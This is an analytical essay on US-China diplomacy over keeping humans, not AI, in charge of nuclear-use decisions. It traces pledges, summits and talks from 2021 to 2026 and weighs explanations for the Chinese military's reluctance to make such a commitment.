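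The United States had removed the principle from a text meant for other countries but kept its own promise. Early that same November, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks repeated the posture review's pledge almost word for word. The clause returned in very similar language in September 2024, in the "Blueprint for Action" on military AI produced at a summit in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, counted 60 countries that supported the blueprint. They included the United States, Britain and France, but not the other two permanent members of the Security Council, China and Russia, whose agreement mattered most.

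### Whether the American pledge still stands

In October 2024, a few weeks before the leaders met in Lima, Biden signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSM-25. A framework issued with it barred federal agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing humans from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. This restated the 2022 pledge as a rule that officials had to follow, but it gave China no new assurance because the president could cancel the rule.

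In the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". This is narrower than the Pentagon's pledge because it covers only carrying out an order, not the warnings and advice that come before one. It is also more durable, because a president cannot repeal a statute alone.

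On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced NSM-25, Biden's memorandum, with his own. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's document outdated and criticized its "ideological mandates". Edwards's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026) reports that the new memorandum also rescinded the guidance associated with the old one. That presumably includes the framework, and with it the explicit ban. The Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes provisions on autonomous weapons, surveillance and respect for the chain of command, but mentions none on nuclear weapons. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and that other offices were to write a new policy for AI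 in national security systems.

None of this seems to have been aimed at the nuclear pledge, which the same administration had just repeated. In a May 2026 report for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, it promised that a human would always remain in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions on starting or ending nuclear use. The United States highlighted the report at the conference and held a side event about it. The Arms Control Association still records this as American policy in its list, which it last reviewed in July, when the old memorandum was no longer in force.

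The new wording drops the phrase "all actions critical to", which may have been only an editorial change. Read strictly, the pledge is now broader because it is no longer limited to critical actions. But it also no longer requires a person at every one of them, so a government that wanted to evade the pledge could argue that one human somewhere in the process was enough.

The pledge therefore stands, and it is now Trump's as well as Biden's. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which first contained it, is less secure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports the Pentagon policy chief's statement that there would be no new review, so no document has formally replaced the 2022 text. However, the Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was planning to revise its guidance on nuclear use, with more emphasis on tactical weapons and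 limited strikes. Despite these changes, the administration has chosen to keep the promise for now, though it could drop it without any other country's agreement.

### What China had declared

Since its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In a Chinese account reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the government calls its declared policy on nuclear use "the most practical measure of transparency". The policy restricts when China would use nuclear weapons but does not settle whether a person or a computer would make the decision. A computer could order retaliation after a real attack without violating the no-first-use promise.

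Beijing addressed military AI in a position paper of December 2021, ten months before the Pentagon published its pledge. In a passage that Lonergan quotes, the Chinese government warned that military AI could lead to "strategic miscalculation", weaken trust, escalate conflicts and damage the "global strategic balance". Diplomats usually mean nuclear weapons when they talk about strategic balance, so Chinese officials had evidently thought about the nuclear risk. But in this warning the government named no weapon, described a danger to the world in general, and made no commitment about how it would run its own forces.

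The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, is broader still and mostly about civilian technology. It calls for AI to remain under human control and asks states, especially major powers, to be prudent in using it for military purposes. It does not mention nuclear weapons. The initiative was Beijing's most recent public position on AI when Xi and Biden discussed the subject in California the following month.

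The American pledge of 2022 was about nuclear decisions and did not mention AI, while the Chinese papers set out a general principle for AI without mentioning nuclear decisions. Beijing could reasonably claim that its principle already covered them, and Washington could just as reasonably reply that a principle for all AI, from chatbots to drones, contained nothing specific to nuclear weapons.

China's arms control white paper of November 2025, published a year after Lima, came the closest of these papers to a rule for weapons. It called for humans to bear "ultimate responsibility" and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", to prevent unauthorised actions. It does not specify which systems are relevant. Nor does holding humans responsible require them to make the decision, since a commander can answer for a launch that a machine chose. The stated aim of preventing unauthorised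 actions suggests that the leadership was worried about weapons firing without its permission. A launch that the leadership itself ordered because of a false warning would not be unauthorised.

The wording again sets out a principle for everyone, and China does not promise in it to keep people involved in its own nuclear decisions. The earliest entry for China in the Arms Control Association's list of national pledges is the statement Xi made with Biden in Lima.

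## Asking China for a commitment on AI and nuclear weapons

Before Lima, American officials made three different requests to China about military AI, and later accounts often run them together.

- An agenda item. The Pentagon asked the PLA to let military AI come up in their talks. Agreeing would have committed the PLA to little more than an hour of conversation.
- A standing dialogue. Washington wanted people from both governments to keep meeting about AI. China would have had to choose a delegation and decide what it could say.
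- A promise. Washington wanted Beijing to declare that humans, and never AI, would decide on nuclear use. Beijing could have done this in a press release without meeting anyone.

By September 2024 the PLA had refused the agenda item twice, Chinese diplomats had held a first session of talks on AI in general, and Beijing had not made the promise. China's refusal of one request was weak evidence of how it would answer the others. Officers may decline to discuss a subject even when their leader is willing to make a promise about it, and Xi made one two months later.

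### The Pentagon's two attempts

The evidence that the PLA refused comes from Gregory Allen, the former Pentagon official. He wrote in a 2022 CSIS commentary that while he was at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon twice asked the Chinese military for a dialogue on reducing the risks of AI, and that both times the PLA refused to allow the topic on the agenda.

The idea had support from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, which recommended in March 2021 that the Pentagon discuss with the PLA how AI affects stability in a crisis. Allen also wanted to learn basic facts about the PLA, such as how it tests its AI systems and who is responsible for preventing accidents. He wrote that the United States knew very little about either.

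Allen was well placed to know about the requests, and he could legally disclose them because nearly everything Washington tells Beijing in formal channels is unclassified. But he gives no dates, names no meetings or officers, and does not report any reasons the PLA gave. He also does not say that the proposed talks would have covered nuclear command, although his main example of the danger was a faulty early-warning system. He was arguing that the world should know which side was refusing to talk. His testimony is decent evidence that the PLA twice kept military AI off the agenda, but it does not show what Chinese officers thought about AI in nuclear command, or whether anyone had asked them.

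Allen noted that the US government had not publicly acknowledged the requests. After the November 2023 summit, Lawfare observed that the two countries did not seem to have had many direct conversations about military AI. That observation and the PLA's long record of avoiding nuclear talks are consistent with Allen's account, but they don't confirm it. The Pentagon could confirm or refute it by publishing the exchanges.

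The refusals annoyed Allen even more because prominent Chinese figures were calling for such talks. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, wrote in the New York Times in 2020 that the two countries would almost certainly need more rules, including on AI. Fu Ying, vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, published similar appeals. In November 2021 the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, celebrated a Chinese call at the United Nations for regulation of military AI. Allen concluded that China was earning a good reputation by calling for dialogue while avoiding the drawbacks of taking part.

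That is a fair description of the effect, but it may overstate how coordinated the Chinese side was. A legislator, a diplomat in New York or a colonel writing in a newspaper cannot set the agenda for a meeting with the Pentagon. None of the appeals Allen cites was an invitation to the Pentagon.

A Chinese promise about AI and nuclear weapons would need careful reading, because Chinese statements on military AI can promise less than they appear to. Allen recalled that Chinese papers submitted to the UN in 2016 and 2018 supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons but not on developing them, while Chinese companies advertised such weapons for export. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) explains that Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if nobody can oversee it or switch it off once released. A ban on weapons that meet this definition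 would not cover most of what any military wants to build.

### The summit near San Francisco

The subject reached Biden and Xi in November 2023. They were due to meet at Woodside, California, on Wednesday the 15th. The previous Saturday, the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong published *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang. Citing unnamed sources, the story reported that the two leaders were about to renounce AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads.

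The nuclear half of the story was more believable than the ban on autonomous drones, which was never likely because Washington had spent the year arguing against binding limits on such weapons. Joe Wang, who had worked at the State Department and the National Security Council, told Breaking Defense that any agreement with China at that point would be "low-hanging fruit" and that a nuclear agreement was an ideal candidate. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, said that the White House was interested in limiting AI in nuclear command and that China had signalled interest in discussing rules for AI.

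Others expected much less. Matt Murray, the US ambassador to the regional economic forum that had brought the leaders to California, said beforehand that he did not foresee an agreement on AI. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thought the two sides might not be ready for a formal one. Bishop (2023) wrote in his China newsletter (*Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations; Xi speeches to PLA*) that he "would be shocked" by a pledge but had heard of a possible working group. According to Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*, Bishop also wrote that Beijing wanted the group so it could complain about American controls on technology.

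The sceptics were right. After the summit, Biden announced that the two governments would "get our experts together" to discuss the risks and safety of AI. Neither he nor the official American summary mentioned nuclear weapons in connection with those talks. The New York Times, quoted by Lawfare, reported that the leaders had set up no formal discussions on keeping AI out of nuclear command. Biden's aides said instead that Jake Sullivan would keep talking with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

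The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) later described the outcome as a shared view that government experts should meet about the risks of advanced AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry also referred to an "important consensus" between the leaders. Biden obtained a dialogue on AI in general, but not the promise he wanted on nuclear weapons. Two senior officials were to pursue the nuclear question in private, without a delegation or a timetable.

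It is less clear whether Xi refused anything at Woodside. Press reports before the meeting indicated that Washington wanted either an agreement on nuclear command or a formal dialogue about it. None of these accounts describes a text that Biden offered and Xi turned down. Wang's role also meant that diplomats were now handling the question instead of soldiers. This got around the PLA's refusal to discuss AI, but gave Washington no more access to the officers who would have to carry out a promise.

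### A public appeal and a meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi discussed AI again by telephone on 2 April 2024, as NY1 (2024) reported. On 26 April Wang and Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, agreed in Beijing that the expert talks would begin within weeks.

Washington then asked publicly for a promise. On 2 May Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, told reporters at an online briefing that the United States, Britain and France had committed to having humans make decisions on nuclear use. "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," he said. Torode (2024), in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*, reported that Dean also thought such a statement would be welcome among the five permanent members of the Security Council. China's defence ministry did not immediately respond to Torode's request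 for comment.

Dean was asking for a parallel declaration, which China could have written in its own words. He also described the commitment more narrowly than the Pentagon had in 2022. In the remarks Fox News quotes, he spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the United States "would never defer" to AI. A Chinese statement on that decision alone would apparently have satisfied him.

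In GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, Alex Brideau of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, said that Washington was seeking public assurance and was not claiming that China or Russia planned to put AI in charge of their weapons. This seems a better reading than taking the appeal as an accusation, because Dean offered no evidence of such plans in the reported remarks and called the commitment a norm of responsible behaviour.

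The expert talks took place in Geneva on 14 May. The day before, the White House said the two governments would discuss their understanding of the risks of advanced AI and their plans for addressing them. When reporters asked whether nuclear command would be a priority, a US spokesperson declined to confirm that it would, according to Liang and Kuramitsu.

Each government then published its own summary. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reproduced and translated the Chinese Foreign Ministry's.

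| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the delegation | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Others present | Commerce Department | Science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Party's foreign affairs office |
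| Defence officials listed | None | None |
| Main theme | Safe and trustworthy AI, and open lines of communication | AI for good, with the UN leading on global rules |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on Chinese AI |
| Nuclear weapons | No mention | No mention |

The Pentagon had wanted to discuss military AI with the PLA, but neither summary lists anyone from either institution. The lists suggest that the talks could produce an exchange of views on AI but not a commitment, because Yang, a diplomat responsible for relations with North America, could not make promises about the command of China's nuclear forces.

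The choice of delegation leaders also shows that the two governments saw the meeting differently. Chhabra and Center both worked mainly on emerging technology, and Project Syndicate links their selection to an American focus on concrete risks that the government can manage or regulate. China sent an official who handled relations with the United States, which suggests that it saw AI as one more part of that relationship.

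China's complaint about "restrictions and pressure" referred to American export controls, especially on the advanced chips used to train AI. Bishop had predicted this complaint in November. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, in the state-run Global Times, cited observers who thought China was open to cooperation and blamed Washington's determination to compete over AI for getting in the way. Chhabra later said that the controls were not up for negotiation in this channel. They were Beijing's main concern, and the nuclear promise that Washington wanted was not officially on the agenda either.

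PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* found hints of tension in the two governments' summaries, though both governments called the discussion constructive. Neither summary gave a date for another session. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary by Manoj Harjani for the Singapore institute RSIS, described a meeting of mid-level officials that neither side had expected to produce results. Harjani valued the meeting mainly as a precedent and suggested that future sessions discuss human decisions on nuclear weapons.

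### "Not agreed by China to date"

The clearest American statement about China's position came on 24 June, during a public event at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute. Ellen Nakashima of the Washington Post interviewed Chhabra and asked several questions at once about the Geneva talks, including whether AI in nuclear command had come up.

The Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024), records the exchange. Chhabra replied that Washington did not want autonomous systems anywhere near a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. He called this a long-standing policy with wide support among allies. Nakashima asked whether that included China. "Not agreed by China to date," he said, and repeated it. He added that every country should sign up, then discussed the purpose of the AI talks in general. He did not say whether the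 subject had come up in Geneva.

Press accounts went further than Chhabra did. The Washington Times reported that day that Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces during the Geneva talks, and in September GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) said that the White House had disclosed a Chinese refusal. Both may be correct, but Chhabra's words do not establish either claim, because "not agreed" could describe a government that had refused, asked for more time or failed to answer. The transcript shows only that Beijing had not made the promise after several months and at least one public invitation.

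Chhabra would not describe the private talks in detail, but he said the Chinese message was sometimes that the West was free to worry about safety while China would concentrate on putting AI to use. He also said that the two governments first had to agree on what the main risks were. Some people in the audience had taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, and he thought the two sides' attitudes did not overlap much there either.

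Brookings (2025), which organises a long-running unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, reported that its American and Chinese participants both wanted to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. The two teams had struggled because they lacked common definitions for basic AI terms, and in August 2024 they published a glossary. The experts' agreement did not bind either government, but it suggests that Beijing's hesitation was not simply due to Chinese specialists wanting to let machines make the decision.

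Kurt Campbell had sounded more hopeful earlier that morning, when an officer from the US Joint Staff asked him what the administration wanted from contacts with the Chinese military. Campbell said that China might discuss nuclear issues other than limits on its arsenal. He then mentioned the "initial discussion on AI" and said he thought both countries understood, "on some level", the challenges that AI posed for military command, particularly of nuclear weapons.

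Campbell's statement was cautious, but others repeated it less cautiously. Nakashima suggested to Chhabra that Campbell had described particular Chinese concerns about AI in nuclear command, though Campbell had spoken of both countries. The Washington Times reported that he had named AI as one of the nuclear issues China might discuss. The order of his remarks makes that a reasonable inference, but he did not quite say it. Still, Campbell had identified a real opportunity, because a promise about who decides on nuclear use would not require China to give up any warheads.

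Campbell recalled that calls had gone unanswered in earlier crises, and said that a channel was worth having only if it worked when somebody needed it. According to the Washington Times, the United States hoped that talks on AI would produce a ranking of military uses by risk, an exchange of information about how each side tests its systems, and a Chinese commitment to keep humans in the loop for actions related to nuclear command, but the Geneva talks had produced none of these.

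### The Seoul summit

China's next public opportunity to make the commitment came on 9 and 10 September 2024, when South Korea hosted a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Nearly 100 countries took part. The summit's non-binding "Blueprint for Action" restored the nuclear clause that Washington had dropped from its own declaration. An agency report in Fortune (2024) quotes the blueprint as calling for "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The blueprint went further than Dean's appeal in May, which had asked China only about the decision to use them.

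China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document, although it had been among the roughly 60 countries that backed a "call to action" at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023. DW describes that earlier text as modest and without legal commitments. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the first summit had been more about creating a shared understanding and the second was moving towards action.

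Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) presents Beijing's side. Ma Shengkun, the Foreign Ministry arms control official who led the delegation, told the summit that all countries, especially the major powers, should be prudent and responsible with military AI, respect one another's security concerns, and avoid miscalculation and an arms race. He also encouraged better risk assessment and training. The newspaper said that foreign media had "hyped" China's decision not to back the blueprint, and that about 30 countries that sent government representatives did not endorse it.

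Asked about the summit the next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the delegation had explained China's principles and that other participants had recognised them. She pointed to Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative but did not say why China had stayed out (Fox News, 2024). Ma's appeal to the major powers closely follows a line in that initiative (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023). China had brought its existing position to Seoul, and that position contained nothing specific about nuclear weapons.

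China's failure to sign the Seoul blueprint is weak evidence that it was again refusing the nuclear promise. The blueprint also covered international law, human oversight and risk assessment across military AI, so a government could have objected to any part of it. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) reports that India and Israel also attended without signing, and India later made the nuclear promise on its own. Xi affirmed the principle with Biden in Lima only two months after the Seoul summit. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan called this the first time the two countries had made such a statement.

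## Why the Chinese military held back

Any explanation of the PLA's caution has to account for a mixed record. Chinese officers turned down official nuclear talks both when relations with Washington were good and when they were bad, yet they discussed the same subjects unofficially for more than a decade. The PLA twice kept military AI off the agenda. Beijing at first did not make the promise on AI that Washington wanted, but Xi later affirmed it with Biden in Lima. Analysts and former officials have offered six overlapping explanations, some of which explain the refusal to hold official talks much better than the delay over the promise.

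### Secrecy as protection for a smaller force

Chinese officials and state media have long argued that openness harms the weaker side more. An article in Beijing Review (2012), a state-run magazine, argued in general terms that a strong military deters its enemies by displaying its weapons, while a weaker one becomes more vulnerable by exposing its limited resources. The article concluded that the two should not be held to the same standard.

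A hypothetical surprise attack shows why this matters for nuclear weapons. China has about 620 warheads and the United States roughly 3,700. If the attack destroyed 90 per cent of either stockpile, China would have 62 warheads left and the United States 370. If better information about locations let the attacker destroy 95 per cent, China would have 31 left and the United States 185. The number of surviving warheads halves in both cases, but missile defences might stop a good share of 31 warheads and would have little chance of stopping 185.

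Chinese analysts made a similar argument in the unofficial dialogue, according to Roberts. American officials had assured them that the defence of the US homeland was not meant to stop the large attacks that Russia and China could launch. The analysts replied that China planned no large attack, and that its deterrent depended on the few weapons that would survive an American first strike.

AI makes secrecy more valuable. The Washington Times cited testimony to a congressional commission that AI could process enough sensor data to track mobile missiles and submarines. The newspaper added that Chinese military writers also expect AI to weaken China's nuclear forces in this way. Officers who fear this have little reason to tell the Pentagon how their command network works.

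Chinese participants in the unofficial dialogue said they expected Americans to press them for details about their forces and planning, which they were unwilling to give. They thought this would make official talks adversarial, like those between Washington and Moscow. They were right to expect pressure, since in May 2024 Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department promised senators that Washington would "increase diplomatic pressure" on China to be more open, as Liang and Kuramitsu reported.

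Fu Cong, then head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, defended the secrecy in a 2020 interview with a Russian newspaper. He argued that America's "hostile policies" obliged China to keep some ambiguity about its arsenal, Lo reported in the South China Morning Post. Fu said China would join talks on limiting weapons only if the United States committed to cutting its arsenal to a level similar to China's. By current estimates, the United States would have to give up more than four-fifths of its stockpile.

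This reflects an older suspicion that arms control is a trick. In 1964 the Chinese government called the Partial Test Ban Treaty a "big fraud" meant to preserve the nuclear monopoly of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* Yao Yunzhu, the retired PLA general, wrote that Chinese participants in the unofficial dialogue worried about "hidden agendas" when the United States tried to bring China into its disarmament talks with Russia. Roberts found that they saw arms control as an American tool for constraining adversaries, and feared that the United States wanted to lure China into an arms race and win it.

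The two countries also mean different things by "arms race". Li Bin of Tsinghua University explains in the Arms Control Association's *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* that Americans usually mean two rivals who each build weapons to feel safer. The Chinese mean a contest for world leadership, which is how they see the Cold War. An invitation to negotiate as the Soviet Union did can therefore look like an invitation to join that kind of contest.

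Some Chinese also suspect that the talks are a way of gathering intelligence. Santoro and Gromoll write that Washington sponsored the unofficial dialogue because it needed to know what China wanted and feared, and they count the rare information it obtained as a gain. Learning what the other side thinks is the purpose of any dialogue, but a PLA security officer would find much in their review to confirm that suspicion.

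However, secrecy protects Chinese forces less than it once did. Researchers abroad found three new fields of missile silos. Tong Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, argues that Xi values the build-up mainly for its political effect on Washington. On this view, Beijing denies the build-up in public but expects American intelligence to notice it. Zhao adds that many Chinese nuclear experts learned of the silos only from the foreign researchers. Withholding the information from them did nothing to protect the silos from American targeting, so at least some of the secrecy is a political habit.

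China's habit of secrecy about its arsenal can also be reassuring. Its arms control white paper of November 2025, the first since 2005, gave little new detail about the arsenal. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, points out that greater openness would not necessarily have been good news, because it could have meant that China was moving away from a defensive posture.

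The need for secrecy is a good explanation for the PLA's reluctance to discuss its forces, but a less convincing one for China's response to the modest American proposals of 2023. Notifying Washington of missile launches would have revealed little, and China already had such an arrangement with Russia. Secrecy also does not explain the delay over AI. Promising that humans will decide on nuclear use would not help an enemy locate China's weapons, so Xi could have made the promise he made in Lima just as safely a year earlier.

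### No first use and mutual vulnerability

In almost every session of the unofficial dialogue, Chinese participants sought a sign that the United States would not try to make itself invulnerable. They particularly wanted Washington to pledge that it would not use nuclear weapons first and that it would accept mutual vulnerability, a situation in which each country can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Accepting mutual vulnerability would have required Washington to limit its missile defences and some other weapons.

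The demand follows from China's view of how disarmament should proceed. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China believes that countries should first constrain the use of nuclear weapons and eliminate them later. Roberts reports that the PLA's official dictionary defines parity as mutual vulnerability, regardless of how many weapons each side has. The Chinese therefore see an American request to begin with data about warheads as the wrong place to start.

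American participants, some of them very senior, conceded in private that mutual vulnerability was already an "objective fact". But they said no president could tell the public, Congress and allies such as Japan that he accepted it. They rejected a no-first-use pledge for similar reasons, saying that nobody could verify it and that it might frighten Japan or South Korea into building nuclear weapons. Roberts acknowledged in 2020 that the United States had never answered China's question about mutual vulnerability.

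Santoro and Gromoll find the Chinese position muddled. They argue that if Beijing trusted an American no-first-use pledge, it would not need forces to retaliate, and if it did not trust the pledge, it would gain little from it. They suspect that China really wanted to weaken American alliances. This dismisses the Chinese case too quickly. The Chinese presumably expected each side to adjust its forces to match the pledge, and a cautious government can want a promise and still prepare for it to be broken. Still, Americans had reason to wonder what they would get in return. Some Chinese participants doubted that their country's own pledge would survive conventional strikes on its nuclear missiles, and others asked whether it would apply to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China.

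A more serious problem is that the conditions were never fixed. Chinese participants also asked Washington to show "mutual respect and trust". After the Sunnylands summit in 2013, the Americans concluded that respect meant accepting a Chinese sphere of influence in Asia, which they would not do. Beijing's talk of "ripe" conditions was no clearer, so it was hard to tell whether Beijing was setting terms or refusing.

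Zhao writes that Chinese leaders use "strategic stability" to mean the stability of the whole relationship, including American acceptance of China's political system and respect for what China calls its core interests. Chinese officials increasingly insisted that the two countries steady their political relations before turning to nuclear weapons. In November 2021, after a video summit, Sullivan announced that Biden and Xi had agreed to "look to begin" discussions on strategic stability. If Zhao is right, the two leaders may have meant different things by the term. Nearly three years later, they had made little progress in discussing either the wider relationship or nuclear weapons.

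Timing was also a problem, because Chinese participants in the unofficial dialogue grew more receptive to the American meaning of the term only when the first Trump administration was dropping it.

In Lima, Xi obtained neither an American no-first-use pledge nor acceptance of mutual vulnerability, so these cannot have been conditions for the promise on AI. Zhao's broader version of the explanation fits the events better. Relations had improved since the Woodside summit, and in July 2024 Zhao had recommended, among other things, that the two governments build confidence through discussions of principles of behaviour, led from the top. Four months later Biden and Xi did something close to that. A rule about who may decide to use nuclear weapons also constrains their use, and China has traditionally wanted such constraints to come first.

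### Arms sales and sanctions

China's habit of suspending military contacts after American arms sales to Taiwan suggests that it withholds talks as punishment. If Washington wants the talks more than Beijing does, Beijing loses little by suspending them. The official nuclear talks stopped after an arms sale in 2008, and the unofficial meetings in Beijing stopped after new sanctions in 2018.

Li Bin describes more practical grievances. He wrote in Roberts's collection that the United States had sanctioned organisations that usually took part in the dialogues, and that its border officials harassed individual participants. These measures made meetings difficult to arrange even for people who wanted them, and Americans could easily have mistaken this difficulty for a Chinese tactic.

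But Beijing did not usually punish Washington where it would have hurt most. Santoro and Gromoll found that the Chinese rarely cancelled or postponed the unofficial nuclear dialogue before 2018. Arms sales to Taiwan provoked indignant speeches, after which the meetings usually went ahead without much delay. China also refused official talks in 2006 and 2013, when relations were fairly warm and it had no fresh arms sale to protest against. (It may have protected the unofficial meetings because it found them useful too.)

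Washington used the same tactic when it stopped paying for the unofficial dialogue, and this produced no official talks.

On AI, the obvious concession for Beijing to demand was an end to American export controls on advanced chips. Washington refused to negotiate them in the AI talks, and they were still in force when Xi agreed to the leaders' statement in Lima. He had also suspended the diplomats' arms control talks only four months before. His agreement is hard to explain if he was withholding cooperation on nuclear risk to extract concessions.

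### Little for China to gain

The United States had already promised to keep humans in its nuclear decisions, so it would give up nothing new by making the same promise with China. After the Woodside summit, Lawfare suggested that this made the proposal less attractive to Beijing. It also raised the possibility of reactive devaluation, meaning that Chinese officials might have thought less of the principle because an adversary had proposed it.

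Gregory Allen argued in a CSIS commentary that China had little more to gain by attending a dialogue, because the Pentagon was already publishing a great deal about how it reduced the risks of military AI and China already had the good publicity.

The dispute over THAAD, a US missile defence system, supports this. When the United States planned to deploy it in South Korea, China feared that the radar could track Chinese missiles. Beijing declined Washington's offer of an official technical briefing. American experts then gave a briefing at the unofficial dialogue, where the Chinese asked detailed questions about how quickly the radar could change its role and how many batteries South Korea needed. They clearly wanted the information, and getting it unofficially let them avoid a formal meeting at which the Americans could have expected something in return.

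The argument is weaker when applied to the promise. If Washington gave up nothing by making the promise because it had no intention of letting software launch nuclear weapons, then Beijing should have had nothing to give up for the same reason. A lack of benefit can explain why China was in no hurry, but for China to refuse, it must also have seen some drawback. Beijing may have feared that one promise would lead to requests for more, or disliked appearing to accept American terms. Reactive devaluation is another possible reason, but Lawfare offered it as a conjecture, without evidence of how Chinese officials had weighed the proposal.

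China was also under little pressure from other nuclear powers. Roberts thinks it would not want to be the outlier if the other four permanent members of the Security Council agreed. Before Lima, Russia had not made the promise either, so China was not the only one.

By November 2024 the American offer had not improved. The main difference was its form, since Biden and Xi were now affirming a sentence together and Xi did not have to sign up to an allied text. One would expect this if Chinese officials had objected to the proposal's American origin, or if Xi simply liked being treated as Biden's equal.

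### Who can speak for the PLA

The Foreign Ministry conducts China's arms control diplomacy but has no authority over the PLA. PLA officers understand nuclear command but need the Central Military Commission's approval to discuss it. Chinese delegates therefore have to refer an American question about nuclear command to the Commission before anyone can answer it. This would explain why the Geneva talks on AI, where a diplomat led the Chinese side, produced nothing about nuclear weapons.

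The Party's demand for loyalty also discourages officials from taking the initiative. Zhao writes that Xi usually gives only general instructions on defence, and that officials try to go beyond what they think he wants because falling short is risky. Xi has called for stronger nuclear forces and a "fighting spirit", so an officer who proposed confiding in the Americans would be misjudging what Xi wants.

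Civilians lack the influence to correct the PLA. In the early decades of China's nuclear programme, leading weapons scientists had direct access to the country's leaders, and many senior scientists later favoured arms control. Zhao finds that the scientists have since lost influence while the military has gained it, and that Xi's support shields the PLA from outside oversight. Experts who favoured official talks made no progress.

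NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risk, reported on a 2025 meeting of American and Chinese experts about "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government checks its own safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The participants hoped to include officials in a private capacity at future meetings, which would restore a practice the older dialogue had followed for a decade.

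The PLA's need for permission does not explain why it held back, because the leadership grants permission when it wants the military to take part. PLA officers attended the 2008 talks at the Pentagon and later took part in the Strategic Security Dialogue. Xi's concentration of power should, if anything, have made agreement easier, since he could order the PLA to talk. The most natural explanation for why he didn't is a fear of exposing China's forces.

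The command structure helps to explain what happened in Lima. As head of the Party, the state and the Commission, Xi could affirm the principle without asking anyone below him to take a risk. But he held the same posts at Woodside a year earlier, so his authority alone does not explain the timing. Either Biden did not propose wording at Woodside, or Xi was not yet ready to accept it, and the public record does not show which.

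### The removals at the top

Xi has since removed or put under investigation many of the officers the Americans might have talked to. On 24 January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced that the Party was investigating Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli for suspected serious violations of discipline and law (Jiang 2026, *Senior military officials under investigation*, in the state-run China Daily). Zhang was the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Sullivan had met him in Beijing in August 2024. Liu had been chief of the Joint Staff Department since September 2022, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated*, so he was the officer who spoke to the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs in late 2023.

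The ministry did not specify what either man had done. OPB's *China's top general under investigation in latest military purge* (2026) cites analysts who think Xi's purges are meant to reform the military and secure its loyalty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zhang Youxia's Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge* proposes that Zhang disagreed with Xi about training and building up the forces and had begun to disregard his instructions. Outsiders have no good way to choose between these accounts. Xi had earlier shown unusual trust in Zhang by exempting him from the normal retirement age.

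Other senior officers had already been removed. The Rocket Force lost its two leaders in 2023, and The Washington Times (2025) listed Admiral Miao Hua, the PLA's senior political officer, among those removed later. *Corruption in the People's Liberation Army*, published by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, counted seven members of the Central Military Commission in 2023 and only two, including Xi, after the January 2026 investigations.

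The removals cannot explain the refusals, most of which came earlier. But they damaged the military channels that Washington had only recently restored. Washington's most senior contacts were gone, and anyone who replaced them had good reason to be careful about meeting Americans. The Commission, which would have to approve serious talks, had almost no professional soldiers left. Direct contact with Xi therefore became more important to Washington. A promise from Xi carried as much authority as before, but he had fewer senior officers to advise him on whether the PLA could keep it.

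### What the PLA hopes AI will do

Finally, the PLA may have wanted to keep its options open. It has high hopes for AI, and officers do not like to rule out uses of a technology before they know what it can do.

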